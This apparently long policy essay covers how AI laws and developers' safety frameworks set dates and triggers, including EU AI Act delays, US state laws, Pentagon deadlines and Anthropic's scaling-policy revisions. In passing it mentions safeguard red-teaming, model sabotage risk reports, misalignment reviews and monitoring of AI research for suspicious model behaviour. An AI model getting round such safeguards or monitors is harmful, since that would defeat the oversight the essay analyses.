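Companies' choices also affect what legislators do. If many companies wait, few will be ready in December 2027, and starting the rules then will look disruptive. Legislators would have a strong reason to postpone again, just as a government that had promised not to build levees would build them anyway once people had houses on the flood plain.

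In November 2026, The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* advised companies not to plan on a further extension, partly because the law doesn't link the start to the publication of standards. The advice is sensible, but the lack of a link is weak evidence that legislators will keep the current date. The original act had no such link either, and legislators still postponed its start when the standards were late.

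A better reason to believe the new date will hold is that changing it takes time. The 2026 amendment took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. At that pace, another postponement would take effect before 2 December only if the Commission proposed it by late March 2027, when more standards could still arrive in time. A bill that changed only the dates might pass faster, since disputes over other subjects slowed the last one.

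The EU has also kept some of its other dates. Its transparency rules and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models both took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally planned. Where legislators did give extra time, they sometimes allowed less than the Commission wanted. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the negotiation over a duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market six more months to comply, Parliament proposed three, and they settled on four.

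### Where the standards stand

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the quality management standard, the first to support the AI Act. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. This was almost 41 months after the Commission's original request and 73 days after the high-risk rules were first due to start.

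CEN and CENELEC are developing the quality management standard as part of a broader set. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a company that follows this standard gets the presumption of conformity only for Article 17 of the act, which covers quality management. The company needs other standards to get the same presumption on matters such as data quality, robustness and human oversight.

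The quality management standard took 349 days from the start of public consultation to legal effect. At the same pace, another draft would have to enter consultation by about 18 December 2026 to be usable when the rules for listed uses start. To give companies six months to apply it before then, consultation would have had to begin by about 18 June 2026. One standard is a poor basis for a forecast, because later ones may move faster or slower.

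In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how organisations develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders may soon find the work easier to follow as a result.

Member states have made uneven progress in appointing national authorities. Germany has made its Federal Network Agency the central supervisor and given its financial regulator responsibility for AI in regulated financial services. But in October 2026 member states were still setting up the authorities that monitor the market, according to Andres Ojaver, an Estonian legal consultant cited in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), an Azerbaijani news item.

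If the remaining standards are late again, the rules will still start on 2 December 2027 unless Parliament and Council change the law. Companies will then have to show directly that they meet the act's general requirements, which may cost more and leave them less sure that they comply. National authorities may also interpret the same requirement differently, a risk that Parliament and Council acknowledge in recital 40.

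The Commission could fill the gap with common specifications. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that companies must follow these unless they can show that another solution protects people at least as well. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity as they would under a harmonised standard. The EU could then keep its date without leaving companies to interpret the act on their own, but the Commission would have to finish the specifications early enough for companies to use them. In 2025 it listed common specifications among the measures that were already late.

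A shortage of designated checking bodies would be harder to work around. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside check, so most other companies can assess their own systems. Many products, however, need an outside check that only a body designated under the AI Act can carry out. If too few bodies are ready by 2 August 2028, some manufacturers may be unable to sell new products even if they meet every requirement.

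## How else do governments combine dates and triggers for AI?

The EU considered using a condition to decide when its high-risk rules would apply, but chose fixed dates. Most AI laws use both dates and conditions, for different purposes. American states and South Korea set the date on which duties begin, then use a model's training compute or a company's size to determine who must comply. The US military has also set time limits for putting AI into use.

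### Colorado's moving date

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they only postponed the start date to 30 June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). On 14 May 2026, 47 days before the postponed date, Polis signed a replacement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the 2024 act will never take effect, and the lighter law replacing it starts on 1 January 2027.

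No company ever had to comply with the original act, but its dates twice forced legislators to choose between letting an unpopular law take effect and changing it. In 2025 the only change they could agree on was a later date. Companies that had put off preparing for the original duties were better off than those that had started early.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to concerns about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own rules. The EU reached its deal a week before Polis signed the law, so the agreement can hardly have shaped the text, although the proposal behind it dated from the previous November. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objects that the new law removes many of the original safety and testing requirements. Colorado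 cut more than the EU, which delayed its high-risk requirements but mostly kept them.

LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that enforcement also depends on rules from the state's attorney general, and that a court has put this process on hold. If so, the duties start on the new date, but the penalties depend on a condition that companies cannot predict.

### Duties now, fines later

South Korea kept its start date but delayed the penalties. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and companies must now tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label output that people could mistake for real. But the Ministry of Science and ICT will generally hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the US International Trade Administration. Digital Today, a Korean news site, lists deaths, human rights violations and national damage as exceptions.

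Companies are therefore unlikely to face fines before January 2027, but the grace period has no long-stop date, so they do not know when it will end. An article published by IAPP criticises this arrangement and quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

The Korean method has an advantage over Colorado's postponements because companies already have to build the labels, so they and the ministry can find out what is difficult before anyone pays a fine. But a company that ignores the law risks little until someone suffers serious harm, and the exception for such cases comes too late to prevent that harm. The fine for failing to label AI output is at most 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. A large company would hardly notice this amount, so the grace period probably matters most to start-ups.

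New York also delayed enforcement of its RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators moved the date to January 2027 and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, phases in its duties. Duties to disclose information to the state and protect whistleblowers start on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 1 January 2028 to meet the requirements on safety frameworks and audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on, they must hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance. Neither the California nor the New York law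 requires this, according to DLA Piper (2026).

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the extra year gives developers time to build compliance programmes and combine them with their work for the other two states. It also gives auditors time to learn the job. The date depends on a forecast that, by then, enough firms independent of the developers will understand frontier models well enough to audit them. The EU's similar forecast about technical standards was wrong.

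### What happened to 150 presidential instructions

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, set deadlines for the government itself. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150 separate tasks in the order and found that 72% had deadlines, almost all within a year. In the order's safety section, 90% of tasks had deadlines.

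The White House claimed at each stage that agencies had completed every task that was due. Researchers at Stanford HAI looked for public evidence other than the White House's own fact sheets. *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) covers the first 90 days after the executive order, and *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* covers the first 180.

| Deadline | Tasks due | Confirmed complete | In progress | No conclusive evidence |
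|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) | 8 | 2 |
| Within 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) | 11 | 9 |

Agencies may have done more than the table shows. Some results were secret for security reasons, and the researchers marked a task as in progress if it needed continuing work. For example, the Commerce Department had begun to collect the safety test reports required from developers by the deadline, but it would have to keep collecting them.

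The researchers last updated their line-by-line tracker on 18 June 2024, according to Stanford HAI. About 30 more deadlines fell between the 180-day mark and the order's first anniversary. A White House official told Axios (2024) that agencies had met all the latest ones, but there is no comparable independent count.

Under earlier presidential orders on AI, agencies verifiably completed tasks with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than tasks without them. This supports setting dates, but it does not prove that deadlines caused the difference, because officials tend to give deadlines to concrete tasks, such as publishing a report, which are easier to finish and check than an instruction to "prioritize" something.

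President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The order no longer required agencies to finish the remaining tasks, although they could continue work that they had other legal grounds or reasons to do. Some deadlines may not have passed yet, since the longest allowed up to 600 days and the order had lasted 448. Work completed by its deadline was not protected either, and the rules the administration had issued under the order for agencies' use of AI have also been withdrawn, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*.

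One of the undated tasks was to set a trigger for reporting. The order required the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report and to update the definition regularly. Until the department did, companies had to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This interim threshold had no expiry date, and state laws later used the same number.

### Choosing developers by number

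A legislature that wants to regulate the most advanced AI can choose an indicator and set a threshold, so that the rules apply to any developer or model that passes it. A list of companies would go out of date as new ones appear and models change.

The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. It may then argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on other evidence such as its abilities and number of users. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar role for compute, as a first filter that leads to closer examination.

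Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York adopted the same compute and revenue tests. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's original bill had combined the compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that Illinois also follows California's approach, including the revenue test.

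The revenue test measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its models. It spares universities and small firms, but also a well-funded start-up that trains a very capable model before it sells anything. The test also applies with a delay. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in March 2027 becomes a large developer only in January 2028.

South Korea uses size differently, to decide which foreign companies may need a local representative. One of its tests is an average of at least a million daily Korean users over three months. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* contrasts Korea's use of training compute to identify advanced models with an EU approach based on how people use AI. This contrast holds for the EU's high-risk rules but not for its rules for general-purpose models, which also start from compute.

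### Why a compute threshold ages

A fixed threshold for training compute becomes outdated because algorithms improve. If they become g times as efficient each year, and a certain ability takes C<sub>0</sub> operations to train today, then after t years it takes

C<sub>t</sub> = C<sub>0</sub>/g<sup>t</sup>

Suppose g is 3 and a dangerous ability takes 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the start of 2026. California's threshold easily covers a model with that ability. By the start of 2028, a developer could produce the same ability with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and soon afterwards with less than California's threshold. The EU's lower threshold would cover it for about two more years.

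Meanwhile, developers spend more on training. If the largest training runs also triple in size each year, a model just over the threshold might use a third of the largest run's compute today but only a twenty-seventh in two years. It may then be an ordinary product, but it still counts as a frontier model.

These two problems require opposite corrections, so legislators need to decide what the threshold is for before they update it. They should lower it as algorithms improve if they want to cover a fixed level of danger, but raise it as training runs grow if they want to cover only the most advanced models.

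Thresholds based on training compute also miss computation during use. New York's definition, which IRMI sets out, counts the computing power used to train a model, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and then lets it work 100 times longer on each difficult problem, its answers may become much better, but its training compute stays below the threshold. Counting this extra work would be difficult because the amount varies between users and the developer can change it quickly.

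Governments differ in who can update the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, unless Parliament or the Council objects. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The EU can therefore correct its threshold more easily, while California gives elected legislators control over who the law covers. A yearly review is also slow if the efficiency of algorithms triples between reviews.

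### Clocks that start with an event

Laws on reporting incidents combine a trigger with a time limit because nobody knows in advance when an incident will happen. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White. A company that discovers an incident on Monday 3 May 2027 would have to report it to New York by that Thursday, but would normally have until 18 May to report it to California.

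The time limit prevents a company from stalling after the clock starts. It does less to prevent stalling beforehand, because the company usually sees the evidence first and judges whether an event qualifies. A short limit may encourage the company to investigate more slowly, while a long one leaves officials uninformed during the days when they could help most.

California also requires large developers to send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless a developer notifies the state of another reasonable schedule. Regular reports reveal problems that never become incidents, and companies can file them without admitting that anything has gone wrong.

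An order that Trump signed in June 2026 gives federal officials up to 30 days to examine an advanced model's national security risks before its public release, Fortune (2026) reported. Developers take part voluntarily, so the order cannot stop a company from releasing a model without a review. For developers that take part, the limit prevents an open-ended delay, but the same limit applies however hard a model is to examine.

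### Fast dates at the Pentagon

In August 2023 the US Defense Department launched Replicator, a programme to buy cheap autonomous drones and other uncrewed systems in large numbers to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The department promised to field "multiple thousands" within two years (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds by the deadline. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

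Officials who defended the programme told MeriTalk that thousands more systems were on contract, and supporters say it taught the department to buy new technology faster. The shortfall was foreseeable. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) quotes the military analyst Bill Greenwalt, who warned Congress two months after the launch that the Pentagon's purchasing system could rarely work on such a timetable.

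The public goal set a quantity and a date, but no level of performance that the systems had to reach first. Replicator was still subject to a department directive on autonomous weapons that requires realistic testing. But the department released little about the systems, and in September 2025 the Congressional Research Service still listed their effectiveness and compliance with the directive as questions for Congress. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the department missed its target because some systems failed their tests or because contracts took too long. The first reason would suggest that the department had put safety or quality before the date.

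A January 2026 strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, sets a much shorter time limit for commercial AI models. It orders officials to arrange with suppliers for the military to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A supplier's ability to support this will be a primary criterion in future purchases.

This clock also starts with an event, but the company selling the model chooses when it happens. If a thorough military test took 45 days, officials would have to miss the target, shorten the test, start it before the public release or rely on the company's own results. There is a case for speed, though, because if a company releases a new model every 60 days, a 45-day test would leave the military only 15 days with each model before the next one came out.

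The strategy does not require models to pass a safety test within the 30 days. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Another part of the strategy calls for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of AI. Defense One criticised this because it would hold AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force, rather than a higher one.

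The Pentagon's deadline thus differs from the FDA's drug-review deadlines, which officials can meet by refusing a drug. Pentagon officials can still turn down a model, but the strategy requires them to measure the speed of deployment in its leading projects and report it monthly. It doesn't require a monthly count of the problems found in testing. An official who delays a model for two more weeks of testing will look slow in the monthly speed reports, even if the tests prevent an accident.

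### Which duties get dates and which get triggers

| Step | What determines the timing | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| A law takes effect in Colorado, New York or Illinois | A date | Companies need to prepare, and everyone can check a date |
| Yearly audits in Illinois | A later date, then every year | Developers and auditors need more preparation |
| Fines in South Korea | An earliest date, with exceptions for serious harm | The ministry wants companies to adapt before it punishes them |
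| Extra duties for large developers | Training compute and revenue | Nobody knows in advance which companies will qualify |
| Incident reports | Discovery, then a time limit | Nobody can schedule an accident |
| Military use of a new model | Public release, then a 30-day target | The department wants to keep up with suppliers |

Governments mostly use dates when many companies have to prepare for the same change. They use triggers for facts they cannot predict, and generally choose facts that are easy to measure. For example, a developer knows how much compute it has used and records its revenue in its accounts.

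None of these laws imposes a duty when a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, although that is closer to what worries legislators. Such a trigger would need a test that regulators could apply to every developer and defend in court. California instead requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies choose these thresholds themselves, but the state can penalise them for breaking their published frameworks.

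## Which triggers have AI developers used?

Several large AI developers published thresholds for dangerous abilities years before California required them to. The developers mostly attached if-then commitments to these thresholds and have often rewritten those commitments as their models improved.

### The first commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, argued for such promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In one of his examples, a company promises that if it has a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, it will make sure consumers can't easily get that guidance. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a promise like this, and it imposes little burden if the danger never appears.

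Anthropic published an early framework of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic defined levels of ability and matched each with a set of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It promised that, whatever other companies did, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

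### When to test

A model can pass a threshold without anyone noticing, so the companies also promised to test their models at set points. They defined these points mainly by effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation.

| Framework | Growth in effective compute that triggered tests | Time limit | Months to reach that growth at 9 times a year | Months at 81 times a year |
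|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | Three months, later six | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | None fixed | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | Three months of fine-tuning | 9.8 | 4.9 |

The last two columns use the normal and doubled rates of progress from Anthropic's example and assume smooth growth. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 12 × ln k / ln g months to grow by a factor of k, where ln is the natural logarithm.

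At the normal rate of progress, Anthropic's three-month limit would have taken effect long before its compute trigger, so the rule worked like a fixed timetable. In October 2024 the company changed the limit to six months. The time limit still takes effect first at the normal rate, but at the doubled rate the compute trigger is reached in less than four months. A rule with both a time limit and a compute trigger therefore leads to more frequent tests when progress speeds up, without anyone having to amend it.

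The tests also had to give early warning. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that passed its tests was supposed to stay below the threshold even with 6 times as much effective compute. The next tests were due at 4 times as much, which left a margin for error. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish this 6-times buffer, because its methods did not allow confident predictions of how abilities would grow. It dropped the 6-times figure in October 2024.

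The company also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff had used the extra time to get better at drawing out the model's full abilities. It doubled the interval between tests to avoid rushing them. Reviewers at the FDA may have felt similar pressure near their deadlines, but they did not have the authority to double their own time limits.

Newer frameworks rely less on fixed multiples. OpenAI now ties its safety reviews to the stages of a model's life. Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind promises to test its most powerful models regularly and to run further tests on any that may show an exceptional jump in ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no compute trigger. These rules can cover improvements that barely change training compute, but they leave more to the company's judgement.

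The EU took a similar approach in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess a model's risks fully before putting it on the market. They also run lighter tests at "trigger points" they define in advance. A trigger point can be an amount of time or training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what it can do on their behalf. The code doesn't set numbers for these, but signatories must justify their choices. They must also generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

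### When a company cannot rule out a danger

Anthropic acted on its best-known trigger in May 2025, while it was still unsure whether the threshold had been reached. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

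Anthropic could not make that case for a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but on 22 May it released the model with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The safeguards included programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around the screening, and better security for the model's weights.

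If the company had needed proof of danger before acting, it could have released the model with weaker safeguards while its staff kept testing. To see why doubt can be enough, let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, L the expected loss if it has and the safeguards are missing, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If the loss is 50 times the cost, a 2% chance is enough.

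The burden of proof also affects how thoroughly a company tests its models. A company that needs stronger safeguards only after proof of danger has an incentive not to look for that proof. Requiring the safeguards until the company can show that the model is safe gives it a reason to develop better tests, but also to accept weak evidence of safety. This second kind of trigger can fire for a harmless model if the tests have become too easy for it.

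OpenAI has acted when it was unsure how capable a model was at cyberattacks. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and applied stricter controls to internal work on the model. It formally classified Astra as Critical 25 days later.

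Anthropic treated doubt differently when the threshold concerned AI research. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but conceded that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Instead of declaring the threshold crossed as a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report gave outsiders much of the analysis that a crossing would have required. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

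### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer includes the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. The table compares this version, including its later amendments, with the policy it replaced.

| | Policy of October 2024 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the company assesses risks | After fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of improvements after training | Every three to six months, and after some new models |
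| What a threshold calls for | Stronger safeguards | Some planned safeguards, and a strong safety argument that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry |
| What happens if safeguards are inadequate | The company does not train or deploy the model | The company promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| How it plans future safety work | By preparing the safeguards for the next threshold | By setting public goals with target dates |

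The regular assessments, called Risk Reports, are now due on a fixed schedule. In each one, Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and whether it has kept to the safeguards it described last time. A report is due even if nothing has changed, and a new model does not bring the date forward. Some conditional triggers remain. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

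Anthropic sets out its goals for future safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will grade its progress against them. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set itself a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined by 1 January 2027. It had only "moderate confidence" in reaching the goal. By its own assessment, it succeeded on 6 October 2026, after building an automated system to search for weaknesses.

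A target date can fall after the danger has already arisen. Better internal testing of this kind is one of the safeguards Anthropic plans for the point when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. The company decided on 10 November 2026 that it had reached that point. If its staff had needed until the target date, the safeguard would have been seven weeks late.

The policy's recommendations for the industry are more demanding than Anthropic's own plans. For example, once AI research is automated, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that not even its chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

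Its remaining promises to delay depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, it will match their level of protection and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

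None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic justified the rewrite by pointing to this situation, which it considers likely enough to prepare for. A single careless competitor is enough to release it from the second promise, so the promises to delay are strongest when Anthropic would lose the least by delaying.

### When is progress twice as fast?

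Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to define a trigger for a concern. In February 2026 the threshold was a model that could compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean either that researchers became twice as productive or that AI improved twice as fast. In April the company clarified that it meant the pace of AI improvement.

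According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The productivity figure comes from interviews and informal polls and may be much too high. Even if it is accurate, faster researchers may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

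In July the company changed the wording again. It now compares the yearly improvement in AI abilities that it observes or expects, r, with two other rates. One is the improvement it would expect without significant help from AI, e. The other is the fastest improvement it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, f. The threshold requires

r ≥ 2 × the larger of e and f

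Suppose that e is 10 points a year on some index and f is 12. Then r must reach 24 to meet the threshold. If progress without AI would have slowed to 6 points a year but AI keeps it at 12, AI has doubled the rate of progress, yet r is no higher than f, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic chose this threshold because AI would then only be offsetting a slowdown, and progress might continue at the same speed rather than accelerate.

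A doubling plausibly caused by automation meets the threshold only if a continuing trend also seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI and "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November 2026, Anthropic did not think its newest model was close to passing the policy's other test, which requires a model to replace the whole research staff at no more than five times the cost.

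METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks. It estimated that scores on the company's index of abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, two years' progress at the old speed takes about 12.6 months, or between 8.6 and 16 months across the interval. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

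The threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, so even a careful measurement could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The estimate also depends on which models the researchers include. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7, and that adding unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. Outsiders who see only released models would underestimate the acceleration.

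Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its public share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

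The policy lets a forecast activate the trigger, because the company may "observe or expect" a doubling. There is a good reason for this: test scores show faster progress only after the faster research has happened, so a company that waits for them may start its safeguards too late. But Anthropic has not published which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so nobody outside the company can judge the forecast.

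It is also unclear how much the decision requires. Anthropic's plans for this point are to keep detailed records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The plans do not include a halt. Some stronger promises, such as outside review of heavily redacted reports, apply only to a model that has itself crossed the threshold. Anthropic may not yet have such a model, because it based its decision on future models and the overall pace of its work. In November it was still assessing what followed from the decision. It announced some delays later that month, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company delayed its next training run "proactively".

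### Did the old promise bind anyone?

Karnofsky defended the February rewrite for three main reasons: collective action, distorted incentives and unclear thresholds.

According to the collective action argument, the danger depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Yet Anthropic also believes that companies copy one another's good practices. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when new recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, other companies soon take an interest in it. A pause might influence competitors too, but Amodei says the effect is strongest when the leading company sets the example, and Anthropic could lose its lead during a long pause.

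If a positive test result would stop a company's work, the people who judge the result have a strong reason to find that the model is below the threshold or that the existing safeguards are good enough. A milder consequence makes it easier to answer honestly. Anthropic's announcement in November fits this argument, since the company declared a threshold met when this did not require a halt. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have decided under the old rule.

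The threshold for automated research was unclear, as its two revisions within five months show. That is a good reason not to stop automatically at an uncertain number, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to stop, because Anthropic could have kept its earlier approach of treating doubt as a reason for caution, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic for, among other things, the loss of its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied by listing costly choices the company had made, including supporting California's AI law, strictly filtering biological questions and delaying one of its models, Mythos. These choices are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. But it made each one when the occasion arose, whereas a commitment is meant to settle the choice beforehand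 so that others can rely on it.

Critics also argue that a trigger isn't binding if the developer that wrote it can rewrite it. Anthropic's rules for changing its policy support this argument. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

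Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard just before a trigger required the company to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees were in a position to steal a model. That argument may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

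Still, the old policy changed what Anthropic did. The company says the policy pushed staff to finish difficult safety work, and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place when Claude Opus 4 came out. By its own account, Anthropic removed the promise to pause before it faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful competitors went ahead. The policy had therefore led to safeguards the company was willing to adopt, but had never had to make it pause against its wishes.

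California law lets the state enforce the frameworks that AI developers publish, which might have made such promises harder to abandon. However, the state may be unable to enforce the promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate document. Calvin criticises that document for containing no binding rules on internal use.

### What outside reviewers could check

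Under its policy, Anthropic hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe. Experts assess safety by reading the unredacted Risk Reports, and they publish their opinions. These experts must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything except confidential information.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. They relied only on the company's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

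METR had much more access for its study of automated research, but it could publish less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and reveal that there were redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

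The extra access led to a disagreement that outsiders could not have found themselves. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. METR calculated from the private version that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July, almost four months before it announced the crossing, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not done so by then.

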